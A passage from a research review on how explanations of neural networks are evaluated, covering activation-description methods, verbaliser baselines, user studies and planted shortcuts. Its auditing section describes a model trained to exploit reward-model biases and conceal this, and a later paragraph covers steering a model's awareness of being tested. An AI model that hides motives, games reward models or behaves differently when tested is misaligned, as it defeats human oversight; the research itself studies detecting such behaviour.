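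Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret the same result differently. If the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's subject is to that of the text, then on average true claims will matter most to the reconstruction, related false claims less and unrelated false claims least. The data follow this order, which the reconstructor could produce without being sensitive to truth as such. They also stress that every deleted claim was about the input text. The test therefore provides no evidence about claims concerning what the activation does, such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

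Steering can test claims of that second type. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a description, rebuild an activation from both the original and the edited version, and take the difference Δ. They then add this difference to the target model's activation, with a chosen strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. When the researchers edited the description to replace the rabbit and related words with a mouse and words to match, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

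The edit in this experiment may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model had been told in its instructions that even numbers would be rewarded, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction. The behaviour itself was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

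Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the answer but think it could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency towards certain outputs. Still, steering is better evidence of faithfulness than FVE is, because the target model's behaviour can contradict the description.

Other case studies also relied on independent evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian speaker well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English without translating the responses.

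The auditing task tests whether activation descriptions help an auditor in practice. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented scientific paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that agents with activation descriptions succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without the descriptions succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

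This result is good evidence that descriptions can help an auditor even when many of their details are false. But the descriptions added nothing when agents could search the documents the model was first trained on, where they quickly found the invented paper. The benefit also depended on the layer, since descriptions from systems that read a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

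The auditing result also does not show whether a higher FVE makes descriptions more useful. The descriptions generally mentioned reward models more often as training progressed, but with an unexplained spike halfway through. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's analysis of publicly released systems, in which FVE rose with reinforcement learning while success at revealing implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated.

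### Recognising an activation and describing it correctly

A description can identify the right activation even if its details are wrong. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently of Anthropic, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev thought this mostly confirmed that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

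Denamganaï tested a released system for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. The system's reconstructor rebuilt an activation from the description of a conversation and from alternative descriptions, and the test recorded which result was closer to the real activation. The original description gave the closer result in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim altered, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original gave the closer result in 60.2% of comparisons. The 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

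The size of the errors helps explain the second result. Altering a claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased it more, by 1.78 degrees, and using another conversation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees.

The experiment treats the original description as true, which Denamganaï acknowledges is a strong assumption. In the MATS researchers' normal run on the same target model, fewer than one in ten claims were true of the text. If the released system is similarly inaccurate, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and even a reconstructor sensitive to truth would have had no basis for favouring the original in those cases. The 60.2% is therefore a better measure of sensitivity to small changes than of sensitivity to truth.

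Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in the descriptions of a released Qwen2.5-7B system. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That share is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if the main test missed effects at the same rate, the share would still be below 10%. Paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, but hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. Dingeto concludes that the reconstruction score depends on the description's general subject and hardly at all on its specific facts.

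Many of those facts may never have been in the activation. Dingeto used a probe, a simple classifier that reads an activation directly, which recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the general subject. If a specific fact is not in the activation, a verbaliser that adds it has to invent it, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to penalise the invention.

Dingeto also found that the two networks developed a code of their own in small artificial systems whose true content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. When a separately trained reconstructor replaced the original one, this dependence largely disappeared, while the dependence on true claims remained.

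There is little sign that released systems use their choice of words as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly. In Denamganaï's experiment, a typical rewrite by another model moved the rebuilt activation by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's. But these tests can't detect a code made of false claims. If "Portuguese fishing villages" stands for Latin American textiles, a French translation still mentions Portuguese fishing villages, so the reconstructor can still use the connection. The paraphrase tests therefore don't rule out the second of the MATS researchers' hypotheses. An independent reconstructor, like Dingeto's, would be a better test of it.

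As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the target model so that a probe can easily read chosen facts from its activations. The probe can then check a description's claims about those facts. In a small language model, the probe scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But a developer has to choose the facts in advance and alter the model, so the method can't check arbitrary claims about an existing model.

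### Tests that a model can pass from the text alone

Even an entirely true description tells a developer nothing new if it only repeats what the input text says. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ask whether methods that describe activations in words reveal privileged information, meaning information in a model's internal state that someone couldn't get from its input or its answers.

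They studied two methods for answering questions about activations, both older than Anthropic's. LIT trains the verbaliser for this task, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without extra training. Earlier work had evaluated both on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The target model processes a text that mentions the country or athlete, and the verbaliser has to answer the question from the target model's activations.

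Li and colleagues added a simple baseline: they gave the same language model the text and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. The average accuracy over six kinds of question was:

| Method | What the verbaliser receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | All activations of a layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
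| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT did better than the baseline on the two kinds of question about athletes when the model was Llama, but neither method did better on average. The verbaliser can already supply the fact that the United States uses the dollar, so it only needs to identify which country the text mentions.

Finding the country in Llama's activations shows that they contain the input. To check whether recovering the input is enough for a good score, Li and colleagues trained another network to rebuild the input text from the activations. They then put the questions to an ordinary Llama model that received only the rebuilt text. Its average accuracy was again 0.64, so a verbaliser could match LIT by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge.

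In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turn this approach into a method that rebuilds the source text from an activation and then has a separate, unchanged model answer questions about it. The method beat its strongest rival by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of texts and by up to 9.3 at recovering details. A user can inspect the rebuilt text, which makes errors easier to notice. But better recovery doesn't resolve the question Li and colleagues raise, since an auditor usually has the original text already.

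To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies and interviews. Each person had six attributes, including a country and a favourite food. In the first version of the data, the attributes fitted the names, so that a name typical of a country usually went with that country. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, the names and attributes were themselves made up. The verbaliser had learned none of this. Accuracy with Llama, averaged over the six attributes, was:

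| What the target model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score collapsed when names no longer revealed the answer. Patchscopes still got some favourite sports and board games right, probably by luck. It produces many outputs per question and is scored as correct if any of them contains the answer, which is easy when there are few common sports to name. When given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled attributes, the verbaliser produced answers that matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so its answers were apparently based on the names.

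In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on facts about made-up people but gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on those facts. A verbaliser that only reported the target model's knowledge should have scored zero. LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37, no lower than when the target model had also learned the facts (0.24 and 0.35). Guessing accounts for some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the comparison gives no sign that the target model's knowledge contributed.

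The zeros in the table are harder to interpret because a verbaliser can fail either by ignoring the activation or because the activation doesn't contain the fact in a readable form. In the data with at most ten values per attribute, a simple probe averaged only 0.25, so the facts were hard to read even for a method with no knowledge of its own. The study used models with about eight billion parameters and did not test natural language autoencoders, but the concern applies to them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their quantitative tests.

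The auditing task is more demanding, because the model's hidden motive isn't in the conversation. But the verbaliser in that experiment started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had already been trained on the documents about the invented paper. The biases of reward models it mentioned may have come from the activation or from that training. An auditor may not mind, since either source reveals what the model has learned, but the difference matters if someone takes the description as evidence that the model was using this knowledge at that moment.

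### What a test must contain to require the model's own information

Most importantly, the test needs a fact that the target model has learned and the verbaliser has not. Li and colleagues suggest training the target model on such facts, as they did with the invented people, or using events that only the target model's training data cover. The answer must also not be guessable from the input, so they shuffled the attributes. A text-only baseline with the same language model shows whether the shuffling worked.

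They also propose questions that the two models answer differently when given the same text. If the verbaliser gives its own answer from the text but switches to the target model's answer when it receives the activation, the activation must have caused the switch. The reversed experiment is a useful negative control. It uses activations from a model that lacks the fact, so a valid test should give a score no better than guessing. If a probe can read the fact from the activation, success is possible, so a low score counts against the verbaliser.

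Denamganaï suggests changing the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. If a researcher steers a model in two different ways while it processes the same conversation, a judge who reads only the conversation can't tell the two cases apart. A verbaliser that tells them apart better than chance must therefore be using the activations.

Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, comes close to this design. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from this awareness on six sets of test questions. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was steered towards awareness and less often when it was steered away, even on tests where its answers never mentioned testing. Steering can change the answers as well as the activations, so a text-only judge of the same transcripts would still be a useful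 control. Denamganaï also points to activation oracles, verbalisers trained to answer free questions about activations, which have recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Such methods can therefore sometimes reveal more than the text, but this doesn't depend on a high reconstruction score, since activation oracles train on questions with known answers.

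## Well-scored explanations tried on people

The auditor in Anthropic's experiment was a language model, but most explanations are for people. If explanations are judged by how much they help people, a proxy is valid only to the extent that people do better with the explanations it scores highly. Researchers measure this by asking people to rate explanations, predict a network's output, or make decisions with the network's help. These measures often disagree, so a proxy that tracks one may track the others poorly.

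### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Many studies ask people to predict the network's output (forward simulation). If the aim is better decisions, this task is itself a proxy. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared it with real decisions in two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. For half of the meals, its explanation was four photographs of meals it classed as similar, and for the other half, a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

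In the first experiment, participants read the true fat content and predicted the AI's verdict. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of the 200 people for failing simple questions, such as what colour the sky is, which left 183. In the second experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves, and 102 of 113 remained after the same check. Of those 102, 65 received the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone and 18 had no AI.

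| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people who predicted | 62% | 38% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people who decided | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's output preferred and trusted the similar meals, while people who made decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. But the people who made decisions were worse at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw the ingredient lists.

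Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in attention. People predicting the AI's answer already know the true fat content, so their knowledge of food can't tell them when the AI will be wrong, and they have to study the explanation. People judging the meal themselves can look at the plate, accept the recommendation and skip the explanation, which saves mental effort that people tend to avoid when they can. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, which may be why they liked them less. In the second, people could take a list as a sign that the AI was competent without checking it. Photographs of similar meals made some errors easy to see, such as when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

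A third study, with only eleven people, supports this account. They made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as the predictors had.

The evidence for a reversal is stronger for preference and trust than for accuracy. Neither experiment found an overall difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation, and the 15-point gap appeared only when the AI was wrong. Still, a developer who had run only the prediction task would have missed that gap. Explanations of either kind improved overall accuracy slightly, to 74%, compared with 68% for recommendations alone and 46% without the AI. People with explanations were still no more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

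As with the ten-word film reviews in the first section, people can often predict an AI just because it is usually right. In the image experiment of *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants expected a correct classification in 73% of trials. The fitted model puts the match between their predictions and the AI's classifications, with 1 as a perfect match, at these values:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
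|---|---|---|
| AI right | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| AI wrong | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Explanations helped when the AI was wrong. If the network classifies most of a test set correctly, the average will show little of this benefit.

### Varying the correctness of an explanation

To test whether faithfulness itself helps people, an experimenter has to change it and keep everything else the same. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using 200 participants and artificial curves. Each curve varied randomly, and the experimenters added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap marked its position, and participants had to work out that a peak there meant A and a valley meant B.

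The experimenters used a simulated AI instead of a trained network. It always gave the class they had built into the curve, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They made worse explanations by shifting the marked region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true one. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Each participant saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

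| Correctness | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and they were also worse at 70% than at 85%. They were not meaningfully worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

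Baer and colleagues see a threshold between 100% and 70%. A steady decline fits the data about as well, since accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second. By 70%, accuracy was so close to the level expected from guessing that it could hardly fall further.

Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Correctness therefore seems to have changed how many people learned to use the explanation. Even the 23 successful people could not always explain what they had understood about the AI. Twelve named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none.

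This is good evidence that a more faithful explanation can help people predict an AI, because the heatmaps differed only in where they pointed. It is less useful for deciding whether a small gain in a score matters. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by that much. They measured correctness by overlap with a known region and leave open whether deletion scores measure the same property. Every participant received an explanation, so the poor results at 70% and 55% could mean that the heatmaps carried too little information or that they drew attention to the wrong place.

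Studies that compare existing explanation methods have given mixed results. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Colin and co-workers in which people learned from heatmaps on images and then predicted the network's output. Correctness scores were not clearly linked to people's accuracy, and for some datasets higher scores went with lower accuracy. But the methods also differed in how complex their heatmaps looked, which may have hidden an effect of correctness.

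Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found more agreement. They compared SHAP, LIME and Anchors on three detectors that classify a text as written by a person or a machine. In one faithfulness test, they removed the words an explanation marked. In another, they mixed sentences from human and machine texts and checked whether the word marked as most important came from the kind of text the detector had named. SHAP did best on the automatic tests.

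In the user study, people first saw the detector's verdicts on some documents and predicted its verdicts on others. They then received explanations for the first set and predicted the second set again. SHAP, which had scored best on the automatic tests, also helped them most. LIME lowered their accuracy, although they rated it the most useful of the three methods. The agreement on SHAP is modest support for the tests, because a proxy unrelated to human performance would rank the best of three methods first a third of the time.

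People have little intuition about the patterns involved in both Baer's curves and the detectors. With photographs, a person can often recognise the object and guess the network's answer whatever the heatmap shows. This may be why a link between correctness and prediction is harder to find with images, but two studies are too few to establish it.

### Decisions with attribution maps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people a photograph with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw one of three kinds of heatmap. GradCAM computes a heatmap from the gradients at a late layer of the network. Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that maximise the network's confidence in its label. The third kind came from a separate program that finds the most conspicuous object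 without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

| What people saw besides label and confidence | Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For the everyday photographs, people's performance didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap, even though one of them contained no information about the classifier. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. That method directly maximises the network's confidence from the marked pixels, which is close to what sufficiency measures. A high sufficiency score therefore doesn't ensure better decisions.

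The size of the harm depends on the sample. Two thirds of the labels in these tests were wrong, half of them because the researchers had tampered with the image to fool the network, so anything that made people more willing to accept a label lowered their accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the untampered dog photographs to match the original dataset, accuracy was highest with the similar images, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the network alone.

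Nguyen and colleagues also correlated three automatic scores with people's accuracy on the correctly labelled images. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for GradCAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for GradCAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets. All three scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that people drew around the object. They don't involve removing any input, so the weak correlations are no direct evidence against deletion tests. Noise may also have weakened the correlations, because as few as two people saw each combination of image and explanation, and with two people accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

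### Placebo explanations

Just seeing an explanation may change a person's decision. To separate this effect from the value of the explanation's content, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) gave some participants a placebo explanation, a bar chart of random importance scores that looked like the real charts.

The 796 participants compared two models that predict the price of Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. Both models predicted prices for New York listings, but one had been trained on Los Angeles listings and was therefore worse. The explanations came from SHAP or from one of two kinds of linear model, ridge and lasso regression. Some participants saw "dense" data with 19 numerical inputs, while others saw "sparse" data with eight more inputs, mostly categories.

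| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On sparse data, people given SHAP explanations scored almost 20 points above guessing but only about nine points above the placebo group, who saw random explanations. Without the placebo group, a reader might credit SHAP with the whole 20 points. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people in the placebo group chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them. That rule gives the correct answer in five of ten dense comparisons and six of ten sparse ones, which closely matches the placebo results.

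The ridge result is the most relevant to faithfulness because the explanation in that condition was the model itself, rather than an approximation that could be unfaithful. Yet on sparse data, people did 13.5 points worse with it than with random bars. A linear model's weights can mislead readers when some inputs are suppressors, and some charts showed only the top few inputs. The rows also involve different underlying models, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of the explanations alone.

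The task was also unusual. Dinu and colleagues note that they measured only whether novices could use ranked importance scores to infer which of two models was more accurate. A faithful explanation of one prediction does not have to show which model is more accurate.

### Highlights that felt helpful

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, tested highlights on a task in which a person selects the best document from a shortlist, as an editor does when assigning reviewers to papers. In a simplified version, 271 participants read a summary and had to identify which of three news articles it came from. A language model gave each article an affinity score, which measured its similarity to the summary. The control group saw only these scores. Other groups also saw highlights in the articles, produced by SHAP, a text summariser, or one of two methods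 designed for the task. These two methods marked words and sentences similar to details in the summary.

People with SHAP highlights chose the right article less often than the control group. The summarising program made people slower and less accurate, while the methods designed for the task made them faster and more accurate. Yet a large majority in every group with highlights said the highlights helped, so a developer who relied on these opinions would have had no reason to reject SHAP.

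*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a related study in which professional fraud analysts judged real online purchases. The analysts did no better with explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, another attribution method, than with the model's score alone. They were the intended users, so inexperience with the task can't explain this result.

### Ratings as a criterion

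Ratings are the easiest of the three human measures to collect. Schuff and colleagues compared them with proxy scores for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia. Each system gives an answer and marks the sentences that support it. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by joint-F1, which combines how much the answer overlaps with the correct one and how much the marked sentences overlap with those people chose.

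Seventy-five people rated ten real systems and five artificial ones made from correct or random answers and sentences. Five people rated each system, each on 25 questions. Their ratings included whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system had found it. Joint-F1 correlated moderately with the rating for understanding, but most correlations between proxy scores and human ratings were below 0.5.

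A factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, gave a similar result. People's ratings of answer correctness fell into the same group as the automatic answer scores. Their ratings of the explanations fell into a different group from joint-F1, the score that determined the ranking, so joint-F1 was a poor summary of what people valued in an explanation. Joint-recall, which penalises missing words and sentences but not superfluous ones, fell into the same group as the explanation ratings.

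The relation between joint-F1 and the ratings also weakened over time, and some correlations became negative for later systems. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. That is possible, but they had only ten real systems and calculated each correlation for those submitted within 12 months of each other, so each is based on very few systems.

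Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Kayser and colleagues of systems that answer questions about images and explain their answers in free text. The best of ten automatic scores correlated at only 0.29 with people's ratings. Such scores typically compare a generated explanation with one that a person wrote, so a good explanation can score poorly because it uses different words.

In these results, the scores don't predict people's opinions well, but opinions are a doubtful measure of whether an explanation helps. Participants rated LIME the most useful explanation of text detectors, yet they were worst at predicting the detectors when they used it. In Baer's experiment, 37% of the people whose explanations were 55% correct agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted it barely better than chance. Ratings correlated consistently with accuracy only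 among people who received fully correct explanations, and those correlations were at most 0.43. A proxy that doesn't match people's ratings might therefore still predict whether they make better decisions.

### What a weak correlation shows

Defenders of faithfulness scores can reply that a faithful explanation may not help people, for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The reader has to understand the explanation, and the facts it gives about the network have to be relevant to her task. If either condition isn't met, even a perfect measure of faithfulness will correlate weakly with human performance.

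Presentation alone can cause such a failure. Schuff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which irrelevant features such as word length distorted how people interpreted a heatmap over text. In Baer's experiment, 23 participants described only the coloured regions, not the curve beneath them, when asked what pattern the AI used. A more accurate heatmap would not have been enough for people who didn't know how to read it.

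The document-matching study illustrates a failure of the task. On its hard questions, the article with the highest affinity score was correct 33.3% of the time, no better than picking one of the three at random. An accurate explanation of that score tells the reader why the model prefers an article, but the preference doesn't help the reader find the correct one. In one example from Chen and Talwalkar, only the correct article mentioned rising river levels. SHAP did not visibly highlight this detail, but the highlights designed for the task, which don't explain the model, did. If the model made little use of the detail, SHAP's omission was correct.

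The reply is a convincing defence of the scores as measures of faithfulness. None of these correlations shows that comprehensiveness or sufficiency mismeasures what a network uses, and several involve scores that measure agreement with people's marks instead. But if the reply is right, a developer can't cite a high faithfulness score as evidence that an explanation will help users. That inference is especially risky given the ridge and SHAP results, where people sometimes did worse with these explanations than with random bars or no explanation.

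A proxy test can instead be built around the user's decision. Chen and Talwalkar describe simulated user evaluations, in which a network receives what the user would see, including the explanation, and learns to predict the right decision. For the fraud analysts, the network would receive the purchase, the model's score and the explanation, and would learn to predict whether the purchase was fraudulent. This is still an information-usefulness test, but it measures usefulness for the analyst's task. Its results agreed with the finding that explanations didn't help the analysts.

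Chen and Talwalkar recommend using the method to choose which explanations to try on people, not to replace such trials. A trained network may find patterns that a person would miss, including the codes from the second section. A bad result is therefore a good reason to drop an explanation, but a good result shows only that the explanation contains useful information, which people may not be able to extract.

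## Trying a score on networks whose reasons are known

If a faithfulness score doesn't predict how well people do with an explanation, its defenders can reply that it measures only faithfulness. To check this, a researcher needs a network whose reasons are already known, so that she can compare the score of the right explanation with the scores of some wrong ones. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evaluation scores in 362 publications into 41 groups and lists the lack of known correct explanations among the field's main difficulties. Some researchers therefore build the reason into the network themselves.

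### Planted shortcuts

Some film-review classifiers ignore most of a review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created shortcuts of this kind on purpose. They copied texts from a dataset, inserted invented marks such as "#0" and "#1" at random places, and labelled each copy according to the marks, whatever the text said. The copies made the training data 20% larger. There were three versions of the rule:

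- A single mark determines the label.
- The mark determines the label only if a second special word is also present.
- Both marks are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The researchers then checked that the networks had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the networks were right at least 99.7% of the time. Networks trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in them indicated the label. The correct inputs here are those that the network relies on, whereas the suppressor benchmarks in an earlier section counted any input related to the label as correct.

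A good explanation should put the planted words at the top of its ranking. The score is precision, the share of planted words among the top-ranked words, where the number of top places equals the number of planted words. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT, a language network pretrained on a large body of text, and an LSTM, an older design that processes a text word by word. For short film-review sentences, the results were:

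| Method | BERT, one mark | BERT, order of two | LSTM, one mark | LSTM, order of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Random scores reached 0.06 and 0.10 on the LSTM. The first two rows use the same gradient, a vector with one number for each dimension of a word's internal representation. They differ only in whether the score is the vector's length or the average of its numbers, yet on BERT one version is almost perfect and the other is poor. A concurrent study found planted words in only 12% to 13% of cases, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to its use of averages. The best method also depends on the network, since gradient × input does worst on BERT and best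 on the LSTM. Each result comes from a single trained network, so small differences mean little, but the differences described here are large.

The experiment ranks explanation methods and doesn't test scores such as comprehensiveness, but the same networks could be used to test them. On BERT, a valid faithfulness score must rank the gradient's length higher than its average, because the average often misses the planted words that the length finds.

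Deletion scores can mislead in such a test. When the experimenter deletes the mark from a copied review, the network has to rely on the ordinary words, which support the planted label about half the time. In those cases confidence would stay high, and the correct explanation would get a comprehensiveness near zero. Bastings and colleagues also built test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label. Their precision results hardly changed, but these test sets would be fairer for a deletion score, because the ordinary words no longer support the planted label.

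### What the network does with the plant

High accuracy confirms that a network uses a planted rule, but doesn't show how. With the rule about the order of two marks, a network that reacted only to the first mark would be right on every test text that contains both. An explanation that highlighted only the first mark would then be faithful, but its precision would be 0.5 at most. Bastings and colleagues also put a lone mark into some of the ordinary training texts without changing the label, so that the network wouldn't treat the copied texts as a different kind of input. This may also teach the network that one mark isn't enough, but the accuracy test doesn't show whether it did.

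The LSTM's 0.51 for the length of the gradient is more likely to reflect a fault in that method than a failed plant. Gradient × input found 92% of the marks in the same network, which would be hard to explain if one of the two had no influence.

Planted reasons are also simpler than natural ones. An invented mark is unambiguous and appears nowhere else in the language, while a real verdict may depend on the tone of a whole paragraph. Even a small change to the planted reason can change how methods rank. On long film reviews, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 on the LSTM when one mark determined the label, but 0.35 when the mark needed a second word beside it. Success on planted words is therefore weak evidence that a method can find subtler reasons. Failure is more informative, because a developer has little reason to trust a method with a hidden shortcut if it misses an obvious one.

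### Changing what a network knows

Planted words work for testing explanations that mark parts of the input. To test explanations written in sentences, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) changes the facts a language model relies on. One copy of the model learns that Rihanna is a researcher, and another learns that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

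This construction tests the faithfulness scores themselves. Let F be a score, u the faithful explanation in a pair and v the unfaithful one. The causal diagnosticity of F is the share of pairs that it puts in the right order:

D(F) = share of pairs with F(u) > F(v)

A score that orders the pairs at random gets 0.5. Earlier work used random importance scores as the unfaithful explanation, but a string of random words would be too easy to tell from a real sentence.

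Several of the scores under test are information-usefulness tests. Simulatability measures how much better a second model predicts the answer when it receives the explanation. Other tests apply to chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replace it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts errors into it. If the answer or its probability changes in these three tests, the model needed the text, and the explanation gets a better score. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer, so the explanation gets a better score if the answer stays the same. CC-SHAP compares the parts of the input that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation.

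Zaman and Srivastava ran the scores on two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives diagnosticity for questions about single facts, like the one about Rihanna, and for questions about how many objects in a list belong to some category:

| Score | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
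| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Filler tokens did best on facts with Qwen, but with Gemma the same score ranked the unfaithful explanation higher in most pairs. Paraphrasing was the most consistent score, beating chance significantly in five of eight combinations of task and model, though never by much. On a further task that required several steps of reasoning, no score beat chance significantly.

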